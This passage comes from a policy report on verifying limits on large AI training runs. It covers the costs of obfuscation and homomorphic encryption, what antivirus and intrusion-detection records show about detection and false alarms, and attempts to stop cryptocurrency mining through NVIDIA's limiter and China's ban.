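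This theorem has the same limitation as Cohen's proof about viruses. It proves that some programs cannot be obfuscated, but those programs were constructed for the proof. It left open whether anyone could obfuscate a useful program, such as one that trains a model.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a more modest standard. An indistinguishability obfuscator, iO, has to satisfy

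iO(*C*₀) ≈ iO(*C*₁) whenever *C*₀ and *C*₁ have the same size and *C*₀(*x*) = *C*₁(*x*) for every input *x*

where ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two apart. With unlimited time this is easy. The obfuscator could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function, and two equivalent programs would become identical. The hard part is doing it efficiently.

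Such an obfuscator would hide how a program computes its output, but not the output itself. Someone reading the obfuscated code could not tell whether the program trains a model and prints its weights, or is a program of the same size that only prints a stored copy of those weights. A verifier that allows only programs on an approved list avoids this problem because it can refuse code it cannot read.

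Cryptographers published the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013, but others broke several of the new assumptions that it and its successors relied on. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proves that such obfuscation exists for all circuits of polynomial size if four problems, which cryptographers had already studied for other purposes, are hard enough. Two involve recovering a secret from linear equations that contain errors. The third is related to the discrete logarithm problem, and the fourth is distinguishing the output of a very simple random-number generator from true randomness.

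An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can still be far too slow to use. The security technologist Bruce Schneier welcomed the theorem but called it "not even remotely close to being practical" in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020). Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has since tried to build a working version. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast. Such a circuit has only 16 possible inputs, so a 16-row table would describe everything it does.

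Even this was only part of the full construction. In his *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, the team's Sora Suegami said that the software hid a built-in key rather than the whole circuit, and that its security settings might be too optimistic. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they made one stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster, but they still describe the field as far from practical because another stage now takes nearly all the time. On the *Machina iO* page of PSE, the foundation's privacy research group, the 2026 roadmap listed a target of 64 input bits by the third quarter and put the project at 10% complete. At about 17 bits per token, 64 bits is less than four tokens for a current language model.

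### How homomorphic encryption works

Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use than obfuscation. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. With fully homomorphic encryption, a client sends encrypted data to a server, which computes on it without the key and returns an encrypted result. The client decrypts the result and gets the same answer the server would have computed from the original data. Craig Gentry presented the first such scheme in his 2009 Stanford thesis, *A Fully Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*, about thirty years after cryptographers first sought one.

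A simpler scheme, which Gentry published with Marten van Dijk and two others in 2010, uses whole numbers. The secret key is an odd number *p*. To encrypt a bit *m*, which is 0 or 1, the client picks a random *q* and a small random *r* and computes

*c* = *pq* + 2*r* + *m*

To decrypt, the client divides *c* by *p* and looks at the remainder, which is 2*r* + *m*. If it is odd, the bit was 1.

Suppose *p* is 101, which is far too small to be secure. One encryption of 1 is 101 × 7 + 6 + 1 = 714, and another is 101 × 5 + 4 + 1 = 510. A server that knows neither *p* nor the bits can multiply the ciphertexts to get 364,140. The client divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the decrypted bit is 1, the product of the two original bits. If the server instead adds the ciphertexts, it gets 1,224. The remainder is then 12, which is even, so the decrypted bit is 0, the sum of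 the two bits without the carry. These two operations are enough to build any computation on bits.

The small random part, called the noise, keeps the scheme secure, but it grows with each multiplication. The first multiplication turned remainders of 7 and 5 into 35. If the server multiplies by 510 again, the remainder should be 175. Because 175 is more than 101, dividing by 101 leaves 74 instead, and the client reads 0 when the answer is 1.

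Gentry's remedy, bootstrapping, refreshes a ciphertext before the noise gets too large. The client gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a less noisy ciphertext of the same value, so the computation can continue as long as necessary.

### Why it is slow

Most recent systems for encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which handles lists of approximate decimal numbers. Each ciphertext is a pair of polynomials. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), each polynomial has 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. A ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and can take up 29 megabytes, or about 880 bytes per number, compared with 2 bytes in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic.

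The model's weights also expand when the server prepares them for use with ciphertexts. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, normally fits in 16 gigabytes. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to run it on encrypted text at 112 terabytes, but presents a way to compress this more than a hundredfold.

Noise adds to the time because it limits how many multiplications a ciphertext can go through before bootstrapping has to refresh it. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers along the list, so programmers have to approximate every other function in a neural network with polynomials, which take more multiplications. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which a fresh ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row before it needs bootstrapping. Each bootstrap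 takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

### Measured costs

In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al., 2026) reported that one H100 took 94.5 seconds to run 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B. Two months earlier, the open-source system Themis (Fan, Chen et al., 2026) had needed 366.4 seconds for the same model and number of tokens on the same type of chip. Both systems only read the prompt, without generating a reply. Unencrypted, this takes about 2 × 10¹² operations (2 × 8 billion parameters × 128 tokens), which an H100 running at 34% of its peak speed would finish in 6 milliseconds. Encryption therefore slowed the faster system by a factor of about 16,000.

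Generating text is slower. Kanpak and Unat ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. Their system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds to generate each new token, about 395 of which went to bootstrapping. The chosen token must stay hidden from the server, so the server has to process the whole vocabulary for each new token.

In *Energy Consumption of TLS, Searchable Encryption and Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Damie, Pop and Posthuma (2025) found that small neural networks used about 100,000 times as much energy on encrypted inputs as on unencrypted ones. Simple linear models used only 100 times as much. The researchers used a different encryption scheme on an ordinary processor, so their figures do not apply to GPUs.

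A design can need much less computation if the client does some of the work. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system for a genomic model in which the client handles the functions that are hard to compute under encryption, with two exchanges per layer. It processes 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s. But the client has to stay online, and the exchanges total about 9 gigabytes for those tokens, traffic that would appear in a provider's network records.

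Published demonstrations of encrypted training are still very small. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network with about 6,800 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on a gaming GPU, and the network was almost as accurate as one trained without encryption (90.35% against 90.41%). Without encryption, the same training would take about 2 billion operations by the 6*ND* rule, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a second. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, adapted a language model with about a billion weights, but left the base weights unencrypted and needed the data's owner to take part throughout.

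### Special chips

AnandTech's *Intel to Build Silicon for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) put computing on encrypted data at 10,000 to 1 million times slower than normal computing. The US defence research agency DARPA was then starting a programme to build chips for encrypted computing. One team in the programme hoped to make it no more than ten times slower than normal, according to USC Viterbi's *TREBUCHET* (2023).

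Intel demonstrated its own chip from the programme, Heracles, in early 2026. *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor on seven basic operations and draws up to 176 watts. AI developers use GPUs rather than general-purpose processors, so these figures overstate how much of the slowdown from homomorphic encryption the chip would remove for them. When Jayashankar and colleagues compared GPUs with published designs for specialised chips, their GPU software matched one design and came within a factor of 4.4 of the fastest. Heracles also cannot run ordinary software, so a customer who ordered thousands of such chips would reveal their purpose to the supplier.

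Better software has probably done more so far to reduce the slowdown. A system published in 2025 took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, under homomorphic encryption on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. You et al. cut this to 24.6 seconds. Any slowdown measured in 2026 may soon be out of date.

### A large job under encryption

The measurements allow a rough estimate for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The system built by You et al. did 2 × 10¹² useful operations in 94.5 seconds, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ per second on each H100. Without encryption, the same chip running at 34% of peak does 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per second. The table assumes that an H100 draws 700 watts in both cases and ignores cooling.

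| For 10²⁶ useful operations | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to finish in 90 days | 38,000 | 590 million |
| Time on 38,000 H100s | 90 days | 3,900 years |
| Electricity for the chips | 57 gigawatt-hours | 900 terawatt-hours |

The last figure is about a fifth of annual US electricity use. Even a run of 10²³ operations, the executive order's threshold for biological models, would need 590,000 H100s for 90 days.

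These estimates understate the compute needed to train on encrypted data. They are based on a forward pass with unencrypted weights, but in such training the weights are also encrypted from the first update on, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more compute than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number. The estimates also use the result for a single chip, which took 94.5 seconds. Eight H100s finished the same job in 25.3 seconds, or 202 chip-seconds. Mihara's training run performed only about 660,000 useful operations per second, though a network that small uses a GPU inefficiently.

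Even with a hundredfold improvement, the 10²⁶ run would need nearly 6 million chips. If the DARPA team met its goal of cutting the slowdown to tenfold, the run would need 380,000 chips, and cost alone would no longer rule it out for a rich state.

### What encryption leaves visible

The developers of these systems acknowledge that they leave some information exposed. Mihara's scheme protects the training examples, weights and gradients, but not the network's dimensions, resource use or timing. Fan and colleagues treat the model, the length of the text and the running time as public. Jayashankar and colleagues accept that the pattern of execution may reveal which model a user queried and how many tokens it generated.

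That pattern is also unusually regular. An ordinary program can skip work depending on its data, but a server computing on encrypted data cannot, because it cannot read the values. Kanpak and Unat's system fixes its whole sequence of operations in advance from public values, such as the model's architecture and the length of the text. Their formula for the number of bootstraps in each step was exactly right for all 20 steps they measured. In principle, someone who could count bootstraps from outside the machine might infer the model's size, but Kanpak and Unat did not test this.

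The server also has to know which operations to perform, so a provider running Mihara's training program could see from the code that it computes gradients and updates weights, even though every number is encrypted. But the provider could not check the training data. Encryption therefore interferes most with rules that depend on that data, such as the one for biological models.

Even when a customer uses encryption, a provider can still work out an upper limit on the customer's computing from its billing records. That limit will be far above the customer's actual AI work, because nearly all the arithmetic goes into the encryption. A hospital running encrypted queries on patient records could appear to be doing thousands of times more AI work than it was, so a rule that counted raw operations would produce false alarms about customers with good reasons for privacy.

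### Who is hiding from whom

Homomorphic encryption protects the holder of the key from the owner of the machine. In all the language-model systems above, a client wants to keep a prompt from a server that follows instructions but may try to read it. For a verifier, the client is a tenant and the server is a cloud provider, so this is the situation in which encryption could matter. Even then, the tenant could use trusted execution environments, which isolate a job from the machine's owner in hardware and add much less computational overhead.

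An operator who is the suspect has little use for obfuscation or homomorphic encryption. It owns the machines and holds the keys, so it doesn't need to hide the data from anyone inside the data centre. The verifier is outside, and ordinary encryption of disks and network links already prevents it from reading them. Damie and colleagues found that TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, only doubles energy use. Homomorphic encryption would multiply the operator's costs by thousands and require more chips and electricity, which an inspector might notice.

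## What antivirus and intrusion detection have achieved

Antivirus companies have worked for about forty years without the perfect detector that Cohen proved impossible. They use the compromise he suggested in 1984, which tolerates some false alarms and misses. Cohen reasoned that an event rare in normal use carries a lot of information when it occurs, so a defender could count such events and investigate when the count passed a threshold.

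He also saw that this would be difficult because a virus uses the same computer services as legitimate programs. A compiler, which turns source code into runnable software, even meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A regulator looking at AI chips has a similar problem, because permitted and prohibited jobs consist largely of the same arithmetic.

### How security software recognises malware

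The oldest method is the signature, a pattern that identifies malware (malicious software) that someone has already analysed. In Cohen's toy example, a virus leaves the number 1234567 on the first line of every program it infects, and a modified "run" command refuses to start any program with that line. The check is fast and rarely wrong, but it misses a virus that uses a different number. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), points out that the writer can make a signature more general. It then catches more variants but also raises more false alarms.

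Heuristics look for suspicious features that many malicious programs share. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues that searches a program's instructions for templates of behaviour, such as a loop that decrypts hidden code or a routine that sends mass email. It returns only "yes" or "don't know", so it avoids the undecidable problem of classifying every program correctly. The tool caught all 14 variants of two email worms. It missed all seven variants of a third because the prototype could not follow calls into one of Microsoft's software libraries. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless programs, although it could not analyse 2.2% of them.

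Behaviour monitoring watches what a program does as it runs and stops it if necessary. According to Evans, such a monitor could in principle be perfect, but only if someone could define malicious behaviour precisely enough to block all of it and nothing useful. He gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose. The program's actions are the same in both cases, so whether it is malicious depends on what the owner wanted.

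Anomaly detection, one kind of behaviour monitoring, learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. It needs no earlier example of an attack, so it can in theory catch new ones. But it also raises false alarms, because people often do unusual things for innocent reasons.

Lists of approved software work the other way round, treating a program as suspect unless someone has cleared it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, advises companies to give staff a central store of approved tools so that anything else stands out. Antivirus vendors also keep lists of harmless files to prevent false alarms. A file can be identical on millions of machines, so a vendor can check it once and reuse the result.

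### What laboratory tests measure

Independent laboratories run the products on real computers against malware collected from the internet. The scores are very high.

| Test | Attacks | Products | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, business, March–April 2026 | 200 live cases, such as malicious web addresses | 16 | 95.5–100% |
| AV-Comparatives, business, March 2026 | 1,000 recent malware files | 16 | 96–100% |
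| AV-TEST, business, March–April 2026 | Nearly 25,000 malware samples | 16 | 100% for seven products |
| AV-Comparatives, targeted attacks, autumn 2025 | 15 attacks built by the testers | 6 | 60–100% |

The first two rows come from AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). None of the 16 products raised a false alarm on common business software, but some did much worse on less common programs. Elastic's product stopped every attack in both tests but wrongly flagged 31 to 65 harmless, less common programs. Evans describes vendors as trading false alarms against misses, and Elastic's result looks like an example. But Bitdefender's product also stopped all 200 live attacks and raised at most five such false alarms, so a better detector can do well on both.

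A perfect score on 200 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%. Both products with perfect scores in April had lost them by July, after two more months of testing. J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that the best products scored 99.8% from March to June, or one miss in 400 cases.

The choice of samples matters more than their number. AV-Comparatives examines tens of thousands of malicious web addresses a year for its tests of consumer products and discards many of them. According to its *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), the testers remove duplicates, doubtful cases, sites that disappear during the test and attacks that fail against an up-to-date computer. They warn that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread samples they used. The samples also cannot include attacks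 that nobody has yet recognised.

AV-TEST, a German laboratory, relies even more on malware already in circulation. The larger part of the test in *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) used samples from recent days that vendors "should have been aware of". For a later product report (AV-TEST, 2026), the laboratory used 224 samples to test protection against new attacks and 11,772 to test detection of widespread malware. Most customers want to know whether a product will stop the malware now circulating, and these tests measure that. A regulator is more interested in how well detectors work against someone who has prepared specifically to avoid them.

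The targeted-attack test comes closer to that. For AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection* (2025), testers built 15 attacks of the kind a skilled intruder might use against one organisation. Three products stopped all 15, two stopped 13 and one stopped nine. The two that stopped 13, from Avast and Kaspersky, had each missed only one of the 200 common attacks in the spring test. CrowdStrike's product, by contrast, missed three common attacks but none of the targeted ones. Fifteen attacks are too few to rank the products.

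Participation was optional, and AV-Comparatives describes the vendors that entered as confident in their products, so the average vendor might do worse. However, most vendors left out or switched off their more advanced monitoring tools, possibly because these can slow computers and raise more false alarms. The test may therefore understate what a determined defender could achieve by using these tools and accepting the drawbacks.

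### False alarms in the laboratory

Selinger reports that AV-TEST copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files onto the test computers and that no product wrongly flagged more than one, a false-alarm rate below one in a million. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) found between 2 and 54 false alarms per product in a test of consumer software, but it doesn't give the number of harmless files, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. AV-Comparatives also points out that no complete collection of legitimate files exists. A laboratory can therefore compare products on the same set of files, but it can't establish how often any of them errs outside the test.

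Most of the files behind these alarms appear to be obscure. Vendors sometimes defend an alarm by saying that the program was too new or not yet on their approved list. AV-Comparatives rejects these excuses, but they show how much the low error rates depend on vendors having seen a file before. Machine learning has not removed the problem. Six of the 19 false alarms from Sophos's product and six of the 23 from Malwarebytes's carried a machine-learning label.

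The products also tend to make the same mistakes. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged Thinkgrinder, a harmless package. Some products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives says that vendors increasingly copy one another's verdicts from services that run a file through many scanners. Three workload classifiers trained on the same data could also share errors, so a regulator should be careful about counting their agreement as three independent pieces of evidence.

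### Attacks that went unnoticed

A laboratory can only test malware that someone has found. To learn about attacks that took place before anyone had discovered them, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of the security company Symantec used old records to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it becomes public. They presented the results in 2012.

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) describes how researchers identified past zero-day attacks. They started with publicly known flaws and used antivirus records to identify malicious files that exploited them. They then searched a history of files on customers' computers for each file's first appearance. If a file was there before the flaw became public, someone had been using it in a zero-day attack. According to eWeek, the data came from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share it.

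Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and eWeek gives a range from 19 days to 30 months. The true durations may be longer, because an attacker could have used a file elsewhere before it reached one of the computers studied. The data also exclude attacks that nobody ever discovered.

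The study is too old for its average to serve as a current figure. Its method is still useful because Symantec's detectors missed these attacks at the time, but the company's archive let researchers find them years later. A verifier who keeps raw readings from a data centre can likewise re-examine them after getting a better detector or a tip from an insider.

More recent figures come from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. Its report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, in which the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news summary, gives a median of 146 days for 2015, so detection has become much faster over the decade.

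Part of the improvement probably has little to do with detectors, because criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom have to make themselves known. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected far longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained jobs as remote IT workers, and the average was 393 days for cases involving a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found.

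The victims' own staff were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, an outside party or the attacker told them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the most persistent intruders chose equipment such as routers, which usually cannot run security software. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so those that discovered a year-old intrusion could no longer establish how it began or what the intruder took.

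Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures rather than to AI, although attackers did use language models to personalise their deceptions and to help malware avoid detection. It mainly recommends good security practice, such as installing security updates quickly and monitoring more of the network.

This is encouraging for anyone defending their own computers. It is less encouraging for a regulator, because the owner of a machine has to carry out good practice, and an operator who is breaking the rules has no reason to follow advice that would help expose the violation.

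### The base-rate calculation

Intrusion detection systems, which watch a network or computer for signs of a break-in, have had more trouble with false alarms than antivirus software has. Axelsson showed that much of this trouble arises because break-ins are rare. When nearly all activity is harmless, even a system that seldom mistakes harmless activity for a break-in can raise more false alarms than real ones.

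He imagined an office with a few dozen computers that together produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Suppose that two intrusions occur daily and each affects 10 records. The share of records that belong to an intrusion, the base rate, is then

P(*I*) = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002

where *I* stands for "intrusion". Let *A* stand for "alarm". The detection rate is then P(*A*|*I*) and the false-alarm rate is P(*A*|¬*I*), where the bar means "given" and ¬ means "not". The person who receives the alarms needs a different number, P(*I*|*A*), which is the probability that an alarm is real.

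To get it, we divide the real alarms by all alarms. Real alarms make up a share P(*I*) × P(*A*|*I*) of everything the detector examines, and false ones make up P(¬*I*) × P(*A*|¬*I*). Therefore

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(¬*I*) P(*A*|¬*I*)]

Bayes' theorem multiplies the false-alarm rate by P(¬*I*), which is 0.99998 and so barely changes it, while the base rate reduces the detection rate by a factor of 50,000.

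If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the share falls to 2%. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, so at that higher rate the office would get about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. How far anyone can trust an alarm therefore depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the share of intrusions the detector catches.

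Axelsson thought even one false alarm for every real one would be too many. Nobody had studied how many false alarms people tolerate in computer security, but research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time.

Axelsson then compared his required false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 with published results. The best systems came close, but several others had rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, at which only between one in 10 and one in 1,000 alarms would be real. In the largest evaluation, which Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, detection rates also fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise in the same way, but Axelsson suspected this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from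 getting the data.

He says his numbers are assumptions, and the result depends on what counts as one event. If an intruder leaves traces in 10,000 records, the base rate is 1,000 times higher and the detector can still be useful with a far higher error rate per record. He mentions this possibility for an intruder who uses a stolen account over a long period. It also matters for AI workloads, because a training run can last months.

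### Why anomaly detection struggled outside the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published a great many anomaly detectors that used machine learning, but network operators had adopted very few. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They mainly argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to examples it has seen, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after seeing only normal activity. That works if the examples cover everything normal, so that whatever remains must be an attack, but on real networks they don't.

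Sommer and Paxson also described several practical difficulties. Internet traffic varies greatly from hour to hour even when nothing is wrong. Errors matter more than in other uses of machine learning, since a wrong book recommendation loses a shop little, while a false alarm may take up hours of an analyst's time. A detector may also correctly flag unusual activity without indicating whether it is harmful. Researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing their systems, because network records contain private information.

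They advised researchers applying machine learning to security to choose a narrow task, understand why the detector works and test it in a real network. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each. Unrepresentative samples were among the most common, and some papers still ignored base rates.

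Practitioners have become more favourable to anomaly detection. Kutscher now advises defenders to look for departures from normal behaviour as well as fixed signs of known attacks, because attackers change their tools and addresses so quickly. His examples are specific, such as unauthorised access to a router or an unusually large number of automated data requests, which is close to what Sommer and Paxson recommended. He gives no error rates, so his advice is evidence that signatures have become less adequate, but not that anomaly detection has become accurate.

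Some of these difficulties should be milder in an AI data centre. A large training run repeats nearly the same cycle for weeks, so its activity is more regular than office network traffic. The verifier would also be looking only for prohibited training, which is narrower than anything an intruder might do. But a laboratory that tries new training methods every week would keep changing what is normal, and the verifier would still have to explain to an inspector why an unusual power reading was suspicious.

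### The vendor's position and the regulator's

The most important difference between an antivirus vendor and a regulator is that the vendor has the cooperation of the machine's owner. Companies want to find malware, so they give antivirus software very deep access. In AV-Comparatives' business test, Bitdefender's product scanned the memory of running programs and inspected the contents of encrypted web connections. Microsoft set its own product to send all samples back to Microsoft. A cloud provider could collect much of the same information about a suspect tenant, if the law and its contracts allowed it.

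The closest security precedents for monitoring a suspect operator are the routers and similar devices on which Mandiant found that intruders lasted longest. Defenders had no sensors there, and some intruders deleted logs and disguised changes to files. Mandiant recommends copying logs immediately to a separate place and treating any interruption as a warning. A hostile operator could block the copying or supply false logs from the start. It would also control the whole building, whereas these intruders controlled only some of the equipment. Antivirus software's high scores on willing customers' laptops are therefore almost no evidence that software could police an unwilling state's data centre.

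Vendors also have far more examples to learn from than a regulator would. Criminals use the same malware on many victims, so a vendor that misses it on one computer can add a signature and protect the rest. Vendors learn from false alarms too, and AV-Comparatives reports that they promptly fixed the ones it found in the business test. A regulator might go years without confirming a single prohibited run. It could record ordinary training jobs on its own machines, as Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, but it would have to invent the disguised ones. Its tests would resemble the 15 handmade attacks more than AV-TEST's 25,000 samples, and they would cover only disguises its staff had thought of.

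Late detection is also less useful to a regulator than to an antivirus vendor. A vendor that discovers an attack after 312 days can still protect everyone the attackers have not yet reached. A 90-day training run would have ended long before then, and the operator would have the finished model. The regulator could still penalize the operator or demand that it delete the weights, but it would be hard to confirm that no copy remained.

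A large training run is much bigger than anything an antivirus vendor looks for, which makes it harder to hide from a regulator. Some of Cohen's viruses took up less than 4,000 bytes, while a run of 10²⁶ operations occupies about 38,000 H100 chips for 90 days by the earlier estimate. Runs that need less computing are easier to hide.

Size also raises the base rate. Suppose a regulator monitors 100 clusters of equal size, and one of them spends a whole quarter on a prohibited run. That run produces 1% of the readings, which is 500 times the base rate in Axelsson's office. With a 70% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 88% of a detector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 1.4% in the office.

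The calculation understates the regulator's difficulty because it assumes that somebody is breaking the rule. If nobody is, every alarm is false. The errors would also be spread unevenly over the readings. A detector that mistakes one permitted job for training will probably make the same mistake every minute that the job runs, so thousands of alarms from one cluster may amount to a single error. More readings of the same kind would not show whether the alarms were false, so an inspector would need another source of information about what the cluster was doing.

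## Attempts to stop cryptocurrency mining by the owners of the machines

Antivirus software runs with the owner's consent, but a regulator who bans a workload has to stop owners from running programs they want to run. The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011), in *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Berlin, said that engineers can make a computer that runs any program, but not one that runs any program except those that a law or a company forbids. Doctorow (2012) turned the talk into an essay, *Lockdown*.

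Doctorow argued that lawmakers can regulate most technologies by banning individual features. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, for example, and people will still have cars. Wheels are too general for this, because nobody can design a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Doctorow thinks a computer is much more like a wheel, but lawmakers who think of programs as features will treat it like a car.

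Some devices, such as games consoles, do run only approved programs. Doctorow replied that such a device is still "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box", meaning added software that overrules its owner. His most extreme example was Sony, which had put hidden software on 6 million music CDs to stop buyers' computers from reading the audio files.

Doctorow's evidence was the history of copy protection. Software publishers added locks to their products, but skilled users removed them and shared the unlocked copies with everyone else. After a 1996 treaty, countries made it illegal to break the locks, but copying still got easier. Doctorow expected later bans on types of program to be just as ineffective, and to lead to more surveillance each time they failed.

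Cryptocurrency mining is a better test of the argument than copying because, like AI training, it takes many machines running for months, and because a chip maker and several governments have tried to stop it. Copying takes one cheap computer and a few seconds, and one successful copy can supply everybody.

### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

Some cryptocurrencies use mining to decide who adds the next batch of transactions to a shared record. Computers race to find a number that gives a small enough result when put through a fixed scrambling function, called a hash. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so a miner's chance of winning depends on its hash rate, the number of guesses it makes per second. The winner receives new coins.

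In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, which people could also use to mine Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency. That February, NVIDIA, which designs the cards, announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would look for "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. (A driver is the software through which a computer operates a card.) Miners could buy a separate line of cards with no display outputs. The limit did not affect cards that people already owned, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

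NVIDIA expected owners to try to remove the limiter. A company spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware would prevent this, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. The card checked each driver for NVIDIA's digital signature.

Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA released a signed driver without the complete limiter. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company could not undo the mistake because the cards accepted the driver as genuine, it had no expiry date, and too many people already had copies. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

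NVIDIA then repaired the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May 2021. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) predicted that, unless the company made another mistake, nobody would be able to mine Ethereum at full speed on the new cards. But by the autumn of 2022 miners had mostly defeated the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

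On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About a month later NVIDIA removed the limiter in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) pointed out. When PC Gamer mined a similar currency on one card with the new driver, the hash rate rose from 75 million to over 103 million guesses per second, so the limiter was still slowing some miners down when NVIDIA removed it.

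NVIDIA had advantages that a regulator of AI training would lack. It designed the chip, the firmware and the driver, and it needed to recognise only one algorithm. Every Ethereum miner had to run that algorithm exactly, because the rest of the network would reject a wrong answer, whereas training programs vary far more.

NVIDIA had no inspectors and could not fine anyone. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day, by Smith's figure, so owners had a reason to look for a way around the mining limiter. A limit built into AI chips could be backed by law, but if software that disabled it were released by mistake even once, that software might still circulate for as long as the chips remained in use.

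The episode fits Doctorow's account of how such controls work and fail. It's harder to tell whether the limiter achieved its purpose of leaving more cards for gamers, because falling coin prices made mining unprofitable for much of 2022 and would have driven miners away anyway.

### China's ban

China's government had far greater powers than NVIDIA. In 2021 it banned all cryptocurrency trading and mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Most of this mining was of Bitcoin, which miners produce with specialised machines that can do nothing else.

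Outsiders can estimate what happened next because miners usually join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards. Pool operators can see roughly where members connect from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) uses location data from several pools. *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), from the mining company Luxor's site Hashrate Index, also draws on machine sales and the use of Luxor's firmware. The table adds an older Cambridge figure from TechSpot's *Bitcoin mining bounces back in China* (2022) and Luxor's estimates for two later quarters from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026).

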